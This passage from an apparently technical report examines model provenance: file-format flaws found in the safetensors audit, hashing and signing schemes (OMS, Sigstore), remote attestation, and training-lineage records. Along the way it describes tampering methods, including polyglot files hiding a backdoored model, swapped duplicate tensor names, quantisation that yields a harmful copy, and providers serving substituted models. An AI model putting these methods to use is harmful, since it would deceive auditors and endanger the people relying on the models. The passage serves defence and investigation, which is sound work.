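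Model file formats were designed mostly for safe and efficient loading rather than for tracing a model's origins. Hugging Face compares safetensors with nine other formats on seven criteria, in what the comparison's author calls a "very personal and probably biased view". The criteria include whether a file from an untrusted source can run code, how much memory loading takes and whether a program can read one tensor at a time, but not lineage or tamper detection. Speed was also a concern. Switching to safetensors cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

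### The 2023 audit of safetensors

Hugging Face offered safetensors as a safe replacement for pickle. To check that it was safe, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI, and Stability AI, a company that develops generative models, commissioned an audit from the security company Trail of Bits. Two consultants worked on the audit during the week of 20 to 24 March 2023. They ran automated tools on the library, read the code, focusing on how it checked its inputs, and wrote tests that saved randomly generated tensors and loaded them again.

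Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, list ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one unrated. EleutherAI, in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reported that the audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. That seems a fair reading for the safetensors loader, although an audit of two person-weeks can't establish that no flaw exists, as both the auditors and their clients acknowledged.

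The auditors' most prominent finding was that the safetensors library ignored extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could append a second file in another format, creating a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. Some formats, including ZIP, tolerate unrelated bytes at the front, and native Keras files are ZIP archives. One program could therefore load the file as a safetensors model while another loaded a different, backdoored model from it. The auditors made working examples with four formats. They also published their report as a polyglot, a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive containing the examples.

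Many formats begin with a fixed signature that identifies them, but a safetensors file begins with an eight-byte header length that its writer can choose. This created a related weakness, because an attacker could pick a length whose bytes matched another format's signature, provided the length was below the library's limit on header size.

The specification was also too loose about JSON and didn't define how a reader should handle a header that listed the same tensor name twice. Dahlgren and colleagues reported that the reference library rejected such files, whereas Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular reader for Go keeps the first. At least one independent safetensors reader already relied on the more tolerant Python tools. Documentation for Safetensors 0.2.8, an early version, described the whole header in a couple of lines and had no rule on repeated names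 or unused bytes.

The unrated problem was that a tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded the original pickle without restrictions, so a malicious file could run code during a conversion meant to make it safe. The auditors left it unrated because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the tool on its hub and, if so, with what protection.

The auditors judged that Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems by 26 April. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end and checks its arithmetic when computing tensor sizes. Hugging Face addressed repeated names by improving the documentation. It added a warning and a confirmation request to the conversion tool, which helps careful users but leaves the unsafe loading in place. It also tried to ban tensors with no elements, but reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain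 them.

The current specification incorporates much of this. It prohibits repeated names, though it warns that some parsers may not enforce the rule, and it requires every byte of data to belong to a listed tensor. It has not adopted two of the auditors' larger suggestions, which were to start the file with a signature and version number, as GGUF does, and eventually to replace the JSON header with a binary one.

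Hugging Face states that the rule on unused bytes prevents polyglots. That claim looks too strong, because the library doesn't inspect the values in a tensor, so an attacker could list the second file as an extra tensor and put it last. The rule still helps because the header would then show the second file's name and size, where an examiner could notice them.

Safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation in 2026. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the format stays the same. PyTorch may adopt it for saving models, and the developers plan to formally support more kinds of quantised numbers. The published plans don't include fields for lineage or hashes.

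### One file, two models

If the hospital's weights file matches the approved hash, the investigator has the approved bytes. But this establishes which model the classifier was running only if every program builds the same model from those bytes, and with an ambiguous file they may not. If the file is a polyglot, the server might load a Keras model from it while the investigator's software loads a safetensors one. The investigator could then confirm the hash, spend weeks testing a harmless model, and mistakenly report that nothing was wrong.

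Repeated names could do the same within a single format. For example, the header of a network with two layers of equal size, *a* and *b*, might list each name twice, with the offsets exchanged the second time. A reader that keeps the first entry for each name loads the layers as the developer intended, while one that keeps the last entry swaps them. Every byte of data belongs to a tensor in both cases, so a check for unused bytes would find nothing, and detecting the problem requires a check for repeated names.

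Milder disagreements can occur without an attacker. The safetensors specification requires the header to begin with a curly bracket, but this check is disabled in the reference code, with a note to add it in a later version. The library would therefore accept a header that begins with a space, while a stricter reader would reject it. GGUF files may store numbers with either the least or the most significant byte first, with no marker to show which. According to ggml, readers should assume the least significant byte comes first. A wrong assumption would garble the file noticeably, so it is less dangerous than a repeated name.

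An examiner can guard against most of this with ordinary care:

- record the program and version that loaded the model in production, and use the same one for at least some tests;
- read the file with a second, independent program and compare the tensors;
- look for repeated names, and for tensors that the architecture has no use for;
- test whether the file also opens in other formats, particularly as a ZIP archive.

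The comparison with a second program is the most useful of these in a dispute. A finding that depends on one program's reading of a file is open to challenge, and getting the same values for every tensor from a second program removes much of the doubt. A more tightly specified format would save some of this work, because developers could use a shared set of test files to confirm that different readers accept and reject the same things. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended this.

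### Empty fields and edited ones

A specification shows where developers could record a fact, but not how often they do. Hugging Face's documentation uses the safetensors file for GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, as an example. The free-form metadata in that file has a single entry, "format", with the value "pt", presumably for PyTorch. It could also have recorded the model's lineage, but it doesn't. One file can't show what is typical, and practice may differ greatly between a large company's releases and a hobbyist's uploads.

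Software fills in some fields, which makes them more common but not always more reliable. Many GGUF files come from conversion scripts (`convert-*.py`), and a change to those scripts added rules of thumb for deriving some metadata values from the text of a model card. A base model named in a GGUF file might therefore be the developer's own statement or a script's interpretation of a description written for human readers, and the entry looks the same in both cases. If the value came from the card, the file will repeat any mistake in it, so an investigator can't treat the card and the file as independent sources.

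Metadata can also change after the developer releases the file. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, distributes a command that changes simple values in an existing GGUF file, and Debian's *gguf-set-metadata* (2026) lists an option to skip the confirmation prompt. The command is useful, for instance, for correcting a wrong setting without converting the whole model again. Text entries, such as the name of a base model, are no better protected than numbers. GGUF has no field that would reveal an edit, and a model with a false base model in its metadata would still load and give the same answers as before.

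## What hashes and signatures prove about a model

A hash stored outside the file would reveal such an edit, but not whether the edit changed the weights. Suppose one copy of the two-tensor file described earlier has a single bit flipped, which turns the bias of −1 into 1. If the program multiplies the matrix by the input (1, −1) and then adds the bias, the second output changes from −2 to 0. Another copy has eight spaces added to the end of the header and N adjusted to match, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Both copies have hashes that look nothing like the original's, and an investigator can't tell from the hashes which copy behaves differently.

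If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, they are identical, including any faults. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function with about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. In the forum thread *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, a user worried that a 16-byte model file was corrupted. The reply listed the bytes and SHA-256 hash of a valid safetensors file with no tensors. If the user's copy had the same hash, the file was meant to contain no tensors and had downloaded correctly.

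SHA-1, which ONNX uses for its optional checksum, is weaker. In 2017, researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest developer could use this to prepare a harmless weights file and a harmful one that share a checksum.

An investigator with an unlabelled file also needs something to compare it with. Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, lets anyone look up a model by the hash of a local file. Civitai's *Model versions* says the search finds nothing if the file belongs to an unpublished version, so a failed search doesn't show that the file came from elsewhere. Hugging Face has no public search of this kind, according to a forum reply by Triskel Data Deterministic AI in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*.

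### Hashing the tensors instead of the file

To find out whether the weights changed, an investigator can hash the tensors separately from the rest of the file. There appears to be no published standard for doing this across formats, so the following rule is only an illustration. For each tensor, hash its name, number type, shape and bytes. Sort the results by tensor name and hash the list. With H as the hash function, the two-tensor model gives:

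```
h_bias   = H("bias",   F32, [2],   00 00 00 3F 00 00 80 BF)
h_weight = H("weight", F32, [2,2], 00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40)
tensor hash = H(h_bias, h_weight)
```

The rule has to mark where each field ends. If a program ran the digits of the shape together, a 1×11 tensor and an 11×1 tensor would both become "111". Both hold eleven numbers, so they could get the same hash.

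Sorting the tensors before hashing gives files the same hash even if they store the same tensors in a different order. Including the names makes the hash change if somebody swaps the names of two equal-sized layers without changing the data.

Some hashes in use would miss that swap. A script on Hugging Face, written for an add-on to an image-generation program, calculates two hashes for safetensors files. The newer one hashes only what follows the header. Skipping the header makes sense because, as a comment in related code on Hugging Face warns, writing user metadata to a file can change the model's hash, but it leaves the names in the header unprotected. The older one hashes 64 kilobytes, starting one megabyte into the file, and keeps only the first eight characters of the result. It would give every file smaller than a megabyte the same value.

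The table compares three ways of hashing the two-tensor model.

| Change | Whole-file hash | Hash of the data after the header | Tensor hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a metadata entry | Changes | Same | Same |
| Store the bias before the matrix | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Split the file, with one tensor in each part | Neither part matches | Neither part matches | Same, if computed over both parts |
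| Rename "bias" to "offset" in the header | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Quantise the weights to 16 bits | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Edit a separate settings file | Same | Same | Same |

The six numbers in this model can be stored exactly in 16 bits, so the quantised copy would produce the same outputs even though all three hashes change. A changed tensor hash doesn't always mean that the model behaves differently.

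An unchanged tensor hash doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way, because the hash doesn't cover separate settings files or, in a GGUF file, the tokenizer, which is stored in the metadata. The hash also depends on the program that reads the header. Two programs that handle repeated tensor names differently would compute different tensor hashes from the same file. A whole-file hash avoids this problem because computing it doesn't require interpreting the format.

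An examiner would do best to compute both the file hash and the tensor hash. If only the tensor hash matches, the weights are intact and the examiner can look for the change in the metadata. If neither matches, hashes of individual tensors can show which ones changed. A difference in only two or three tensors may indicate a targeted edit, although ordinary training that leaves most layers fixed would look much the same.

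llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, includes *llama-gguf-hash*, which hashes each tensor in a GGUF file and the model's tensors as a whole, so that users can check the weights after somebody has updated the metadata. By default it uses a fast hash meant for catching accidental changes, so an examiner would need to select SHA-256 instead. The tool was still in circulation in May 2026, the date of Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026). According to its listing on Ecosyste.ms, gguf-checksum sorts the fields before hashing so that their order in the file doesn't matter. Neither tool produces a hash that an examiner could compare across formats.

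### How OMS signs a model

A hash needs a reference that an intruder can't quietly replace, and a signature can protect one. The leading scheme for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers a model's weights, settings, tokenizer and even datasets as one unit. To sign a model:

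1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory, splitting large files into pieces if necessary, and writes a manifest of paths and hashes.
2. It puts the manifest into a standard form for claims about software, called an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the statement and places both in an envelope.
4. It adds the certificate or public key that a verifier will need and saves everything as one file, usually model.sig, beside the model.

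The signature is detached, meaning it is stored in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that it comes from the expected signer, hashes the model's files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a demonstration in which the user signs one of IBM's Granite language models, deletes config.json, and tries to verify what remains. Verification fails even though the weights are untouched. Checking SmolLM2 against a signed manifest would likewise have detected the later edit to its config.json. The error message in the demonstration, "Signature mismatch", doesn't identify the missing file, so an investigator should print the manifest and compare it with the directory line by line.

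OMS accepts an ordinary private key, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority or a key in a hardware device. All of these require somebody to protect a key for years, and a thief who obtained it could sign anything.

OMS also supports Sigstore, a signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a temporary key and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a public log from which entries cannot be removed. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model so people can verify the signature after the certificate expires. An automated training job can sign the same way under its own identity.

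Sigstore was already popular for ordinary software. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's public release in 2021.

The verifier must know which identity to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check for Granite.Preview@ibm.com, authenticated by IBM's login service. A stranger could put a valid signature on an altered copy of Granite, and only the signer's identity would be wrong.

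The log gives an investigator an independent date by which the signed manifest existed. It also lets a company look for signatures that somebody else made in its name. It does not ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google claims this in its announcement of the signing library. A developer could sign two versions, log both, and send them to different customers. The log would hold evidence of both signatures, but somebody would have to notice it.

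### Who signs and who checks

Version 1.0 of the OMS library came out in April 2025, and Google called it the first stable version. But Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labeled "Alpha".

NVIDIA is the clearest example of signing at scale. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then verify the model with the open-source library. Because the certificate comes from the catalogue's own web service, an intruder who took over the service could replace both the certificate and the signature. Users can guard against this by keeping an earlier copy of the certificate.

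NVIDIA signs models just before publication. The example in its announcement is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match Meta's release. Confirming that would require a signature or hash from Meta.

Google seems to have only prototyped OMS signing on its Kaggle hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says OMS was "integrated" into Kaggle, but then describes a prototype and an experiment. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, also wrote that Google was prototyping it. In the Kaggle design, the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Signing would take almost no effort, but the signature would be only as trustworthy as the account is secure. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

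There seem to be no published figures for 2026 on the share of models that developers sign or users check. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted a different kind of signature, which developers apply to changes in a repository, and found it in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. That count predates OMS and is weak evidence of current practice. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) explains that outsiders couldn't easily verify these signatures because Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own verification results.

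Model producers have probably adopted signing faster than operators have adopted verification. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that producers had begun to sign models, but operators still had to set up verification by hand when deploying them. Kliukovkin, who works on KServe, a widely used system for running models, has proposed an automatic check. In tests with files of up to 140 gigabytes, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The proposal was still under review, but these results suggest that delay is a poor reason to skip verification.

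*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, sets out three levels of maturity in adopting model signing. At the first, a developer signs the model as an opaque set of files. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and other components used to make it. The third adds structured statements about the model's development and properties, which software can check against an organisation's rules. Signing every file in a catalogue, as NVIDIA does, meets the first level. The paper gives no figures for how many organisations have reached each level.

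### Does signing remove the need for a common format?

OMS is a working version of the separate signed manifest discussed earlier. It provides much of the identity and integrity checking that a common format would, and it works with pickle, safetensors and GGUF files. CoSAI considered putting signatures inside model files but rejected the idea because developers would have to adapt an ever-growing number of formats. That seems the right decision. The hospital could have used OMS to sign its approved classifier without waiting for a standards body to agree on a file format.

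A format could still help with the tensor hash, because software has to find each tensor to compute it. Sigstore's library is designed to allow manifests that list individual tensors, but so far it supports only whole files and pieces of files. Developers could add tensor hashes without a new container by agreeing on a rule for names, types, shapes and byte order.

Conversion is harder to deal with because a signature on SmolLM2's safetensors file does not cover a GGUF copy, and many people run quantised copies made by someone other than the model's developer. The quantiser can sign the new file, but that signature can't show that the file came from the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser can sign a backdoored file just as easily.

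The obvious test is to quantise the original again and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything their test required. They all omitted the build environment, which includes the compiler and processor type, and only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release used. The result was zero partly because the test required the build environment, for which GGUF has no field. Someone willing to guess the build environment could reproduce at least three of the files.

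Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four of these repositories. Using only what the publisher had disclosed, they got one exact match. They then supplied two missing details:

- the precision chosen for each tensor, which the file's general label did not fully determine;
- whether the compiler combined a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice.

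With both, they matched seven of the eight files on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM one. Rounding can change the result because the quantising program searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny difference can change which scale it picks. For the types affected by this search, turning off the combined step made the results agree across the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

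The comparison used SHA-256 hashes of individual tensors instead of whole files. The quantising program writes a local file path into the metadata, so an honest copy could not have passed a whole-file hash check. Even the tensor hash was slightly too strict, because in two files on ARM the one remaining mismatch was a tensor whose bytes differed although its numbers were the same.

Most of the missing details would fit in a few metadata fields, or in a signed manifest that lists the inputs and build settings. The calibration file, which holds statistics that guide quantisation, would also need a hash. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one such file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

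### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies whoever approved the files, and that person may be dishonest or mistaken. CoSAI recommends treating signed information as a claim by a named party. The customer decides whether to trust that party and can stop trusting it if the claim proves false. The same applies to statements about training data that a developer adds to the signed file.

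A signature can show that somebody altered a model after release, which may help an innocent developer, but it can also show that the developer released a harmful model. CoSAI therefore can't be right that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

A signature also does not prove who owns a model. A thief can delete the detached signature file and sign the weights again under another name. If the weights are unchanged, the original developer can point to an earlier log entry with the same hashes. If the thief changes even one number in each file, the hashes will no longer match.

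The model may also have been unsound before anyone signed it. Google says its guarantee holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If somebody poisoned the hospital's classifier during training, the vendor would have signed the poisoned weights and the hospital's check would have passed. The check would also pass for a file that two programs read as different models. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and to sign it again when they publish it. An investigator could then work out whether the problem arose before or after the first signature.

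Liu and Tsai cite an attack in which the full-precision model is designed so that honest quantisation produces a harmful copy. Everyone after the attacker can follow the rules, and every hash and signature will still be valid.

A valid signature can also belong to an old version. After a vendor fixes a dangerous fault, an intruder can restore the faulty model along with its genuine signature. The customer therefore needs to know which version to expect as well as which signer. Kliukovkin's proposal includes an expected hash in each deployed model's settings, which would detect the substitution.

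### The model that is serving users

After verification, a server still has to load the files. In Kliukovkin's design, the files are checked once, when the server starts. Another program with access to the same storage could then change them before the server reads them, or before it restarts and reads them again. A customer who rents the model over the internet can't see any of this.

Remote attestation addresses this gap with hardware. The word needs some care, because SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for software security, uses "attestation" for any authenticated statement about software. Remote attestation is a report from a running machine. A design described in *Attestable Audit* (2026) works roughly as follows:

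1. The server runs in a protected virtual machine, and the system records hashes of the software at launch.
2. The server program hashes the model's weights when it loads them.
3. The weights' hash becomes part of the evidence that the hardware signs.
4. The customer compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The customer can trust the weights' hash because the server's code is open to inspection and the first measurement shows that this code is running. The weights can stay secret. If their hash matches the one in the vendor's signed manifest, the customer knows that the server loaded the signed model, provided the hardware and its maker are trustworthy.

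Two systems tie a hash more closely to the model that runs. The system in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reads the model into memory, hashes those bytes, and builds the tensors from the same bytes, so nobody can swap the file on disk between hashing and loading. The one in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup, then issues signed statements that connect that hash to particular inputs, instructions and outputs. Each statement includes a number chosen by the customer, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

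For the hospital, such a statement would be close to the model version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for. But someone would need to have saved it when the classifier made its recommendations, because an attestation made during the inquiry would identify only the model running that day.

Mathematical proofs can do a similar job without special hardware, but they are slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion weights. Like attestation, it also needs the provider's cooperation.

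A customer whose provider won't cooperate can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The same survey describes a statistical test that uses about ten answers to each question and detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. But *FlashProve-Next* (2026) warns that if a provider replaces the model only occasionally, the visible text alone won't reveal it.

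More exact tests repeat the model's calculations, which requires the weights and enough information to reproduce its random choices. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a method that customers can already use on open models with the randomness switched off. A provider could defeat it by running the genuine model only for requests with that setting. With a closed model, customers have no trusted copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. The hospital could check this way whether its rented classifier had changed since the deaths, if it had saved enough answers from before.

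## Records of training lineage and how far they can be checked

Even if the hospital knew exactly which weights its classifier was running, it wouldn't know how the vendor had made them. That information belongs to the training lineage. A full lineage record would list:

- the datasets, each with a name, a version and a hash;
- the training code and the software libraries it used;
- settings such as the learning rate, the order of the examples and the random seeds;
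- the base model, if there was one, with a hash of its weights;
- a hash of each checkpoint;
- every later step that changed the weights, with its own inputs and settings.

The later steps include fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller dataset), merging and quantisation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instructs annotators to count a model as derived from another only if it inherits that model's weights; using the same architecture or code isn't enough. This boundary is sensible but excludes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers without copying any weights.

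### Three linked records

Suppose a developer called Alder publishes a small language model. Birch, a medical software firm, fine-tunes it on patient notes. Cedar, a volunteer, then quantises Birch's model so that it runs on a laptop. Their records could look like this, with every hash cut to four characters:

```
Record 1, signed by Alder            (hash of this record: 1c40)
  weights:            a71e
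  parent:             none
  data:               web text, version 3, hash 90d2
  code and settings:  hash 5b18

Record 2, signed by Birch            (hash of this record: 7e93)
  weights:            c3f0
  parent:             weights a71e, record 1c40
  data:               patient notes, version 1, hash 2fa6
  code and settings:  hash e802

Record 3, signed by Cedar            (hash of this record: b255)
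  weights:            08bd
  parent:             weights c3f0, record 7e93
  data:               calibration file, hash 64c1
  code and settings:  program release, build options, precision of each tensor
```

An investigator who finds Cedar's file on a laptop hashes its tensors, gets the hash 08bd and looks up record 3. The parent entry in record 3 leads to record 2, whose parent entry leads to record 1. The record for a merged model would need an entry for each parent, the merging method and the proportions.

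Each parent entry has two hashes, one of the parent's weights and one of the parent's record. The record hash makes it possible to detect changes Alder makes to its record after Birch signs. If Alder later deletes a dataset from record 1, the hash of that record is no longer 1c40, so it doesn't match the hash in record 2. With only the weights hash, the edited record would match as well as the original.

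If record 2 goes missing, the investigator can tell from record 3 that the laptop's model had a parent whose weights hash to c3f0, but not who made that parent, what it came from or that it was trained on patient notes. Losing record 1 does less damage if Alder's weights are public, because anyone can hash them and recognise a71e, though the investigator still wouldn't know about the web text.

A false link is harder to notice than a missing one. If Birch really started from a competitor's model and entered a71e to hide this, every hash would still match and all three signatures would still be valid. To expose the lie, somebody would have to repeat the fine-tuning from Alder's weights or compare the two sets of weights. An omission is even harder to detect. If Birch also trained on a second dataset and left it out, the hash of the patient notes would still be correct. Cedar's step is the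 easiest to check, since the investigator can quantise c3f0 again. Liu and Tsai reproduced most of the files they tried in this way once they had the build details.

Lineage records can also be wrong by accident. Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI released with many checkpoints so that researchers could study how models change during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a rule that no two checkpoints from different points in a run may have the same hash. In one widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-weight model, files with different checkpoint labels had identical contents, which broke the rule. The files turned out to be copies from a sister model. Comparing hashes revealed that the labels were wrong, but establishing which version was sound required an audit of five generations of copies.

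### Four places to put the record

Model cards on Hugging Face can include tags that name the parent of a fine-tuned model, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) describe in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the hub. The hub also documents adapters, merges and quantised copies. These tags can reveal a lot when developers use them. For example, one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. But a tag holds the parent's name instead of a hash, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that tags are optional and nobody verifies them. The hub's creation dates don't always show which model came first either, because every model uploaded before 2 March 2022 has that date.

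A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are two formats for such lists, originally for ordinary software. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that both have begun to add information specific to AI, such as datasets and training settings.

C2PA is an industry coalition best known for its records of how people made and edited images. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a model's inputs as "ingredients", each with a link and a hash. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, so record 2 would fit this format fairly easily. Each checkpoint can also list the previous checkpoint and the training data. The worked example gives the same hash for the architecture, weights and training data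 files. That can't be right for three different files, so the hash is presumably a placeholder.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft by Sharif (2026), is the closest match to the three-record chain. It describes signed records for the training data, the weights, the quantised copy, the deployed model and each answer, and every record after the first contains a hash of an earlier one. The record for a quantised copy also gives the rounding error in each layer, since an unusually large error might indicate tampering. However, the draft has no record for fine-tuning, and its record for weights has no field for a parent model, so Birch could enter a hash of the patient notes but not a71e.

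Sharif's text is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not an adopted standard, and its "Standards Track" label refers to what the author hopes it will become. Such drafts expire after six months, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed.

| Field | Hub tags | CycloneDX and SPDX | C2PA guidance | Sharif's draft |
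|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name | Related component | Hashed ingredient | No field |
| Training data | Names | Names and links | Hashed ingredients | One hash for the whole collection |
| Code and settings | Free text in the card | Settings, link to code | Optional additions | Only an identifier for the training run |
| Checkpoints | No standard tag | Separate components | Each lists the one before | No field |
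| Merging | Names of the parents | Related components | No specific guidance | No field |
| Quantisation | Parent's name | Related component | No specific guidance | Hashes of source and program, rounding errors |
| Signature | None on the tag | Through additional tools | Yes | Yes |
| Status | In use, voluntary | Published formats; AI parts are newer | Published guidance | Individual draft |

Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX offer no cryptographic verification. C2PA objects more narrowly that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change the hashes in them. Signing the bill of materials is a fairly easy way to solve either problem. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that already produces signed bills of materials during training, with hashes of the inputs.

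In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) proposed combining signatures, model cards and bills of materials so that a company could find every model trained on a poisoned dataset. This search would miss any model whose developer left the dataset field blank. In *AI4DVault*, Sabane and Bissyande describe a registry that would track data sources and later changes to models, but they had not finished building it.

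### How complete hub records are

Most developers seem to leave lineage fields blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 152,246 Hugging Face models in August 2025, nearly all with at least one "like". Only 39,942 (about 26%) could be linked to a dataset on the hub, even counting datasets named by the models they came from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the hub's models named the parent model they were derived from. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the real gap is smaller than it looks, but a blank field doesn't show which models those are.

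The studies disagree about how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues report that 67% do, whereas Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over half have none and in another that over 60% don't. Horwitz and colleagues studied an earlier collection of about 1.5 million models. Even if half of those had cards, and every model added before the later count had one, the total would reach only about 60%. Unless many older models gained cards in the meantime, the two groups must have counted differently. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards increasingly consist of templates and automatically generated text, so having a card may not mean much.

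Erfan and colleagues measured how often individual fields appeared. They took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a collection of 2.9 million, and ran a program that turns each model's public information into a CycloneDX bill of materials. Datasets appeared in 39.35% of the bills and training settings in 25.40%.

These figures measure only whether a field contains something, which can be misleading. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, were more than a placeholder. Other figures are probably too low. No bill gave the model's intended use, but model cards commonly discuss it, so the program may have failed to extract it. The published list of fields also omits the base model, so a model could score high for completeness even if its parent were unknown.

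Even a completed field may name a dataset that can't be found. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names in the models they traced, and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub. Information also gets lost as people build on one another's work. Only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with proper licence notices kept those notices, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notices of the models they used. Lineage records face the same problem as licence notices, since every developer along the way has to pass them on.

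The text of a model card sometimes names the base model when the structured tags don't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 derived models paired with their known bases, with the tags removed from the cards. A simple program that picked out the model names in each card found the correct base in 54.3% of cases, and it was almost always the first name mentioned. A trained method that used the hub's network of relationships ranked the correct base first in 44.2% of cases.

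Software can also predict missing entries from those present. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 98.9% and gives the example of restoring a missing quantisation label. An investigator could use such a prediction as a lead, but anyone who adds it to a record should mark it as a prediction.

These findings concern the completeness of lineage records more than their accuracy. None of the studies compared a large sample of parent tags with independent evidence, so there is still no good estimate of how many tags are false.

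### Proving what went into the training

Birch could falsify record 2 because nobody else observed the training. Two 2023 papers tried to address this problem with training transcripts. Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and that developers should keep enough information to show an inspector how they produced those weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then developed ways to test a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints. One test works because a model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well. If the transcript places a document just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the document slightly better than expected. As with Berghoff's signed record, the inspector needs to see the training data and repeat some of the training.

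A ledger asks less of the inspector. The one in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) starts with hashes of the data and the initial weights, and ends with a hash of the trained model. Each entry is chained to the one before it, along these lines:

```
new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)
```

Changing an early entry changes every later hash, so an auditor can replay the chain and confirm that nobody has edited it. But the paper acknowledges that these checks don't establish whether the training took place as described. Birch could train on two datasets, record only one, and enter the true hash of the final weights. The ledger would pass every check and would only prevent Birch from changing its account later.

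Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority certifies a set of datasets, and each answer from the model comes with a proof that links it to one of them. So far, the system covers only fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that proof of training is of little use without credible information about the data. For example, a proof that Birch used the file with hash 2fa6 wouldn't show that the patient notes were genuine.

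Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it too expensive to prove the entire training of a large language model. They prove something about the finished model instead:

1. The developer fixes the architecture and commits to the weights, much as one would by publishing their hash.
2. The auditor chooses some test passages, too late for the developer to adjust the model to them.
3. The developer proves how well the committed model predicts those passages, without revealing the weights.

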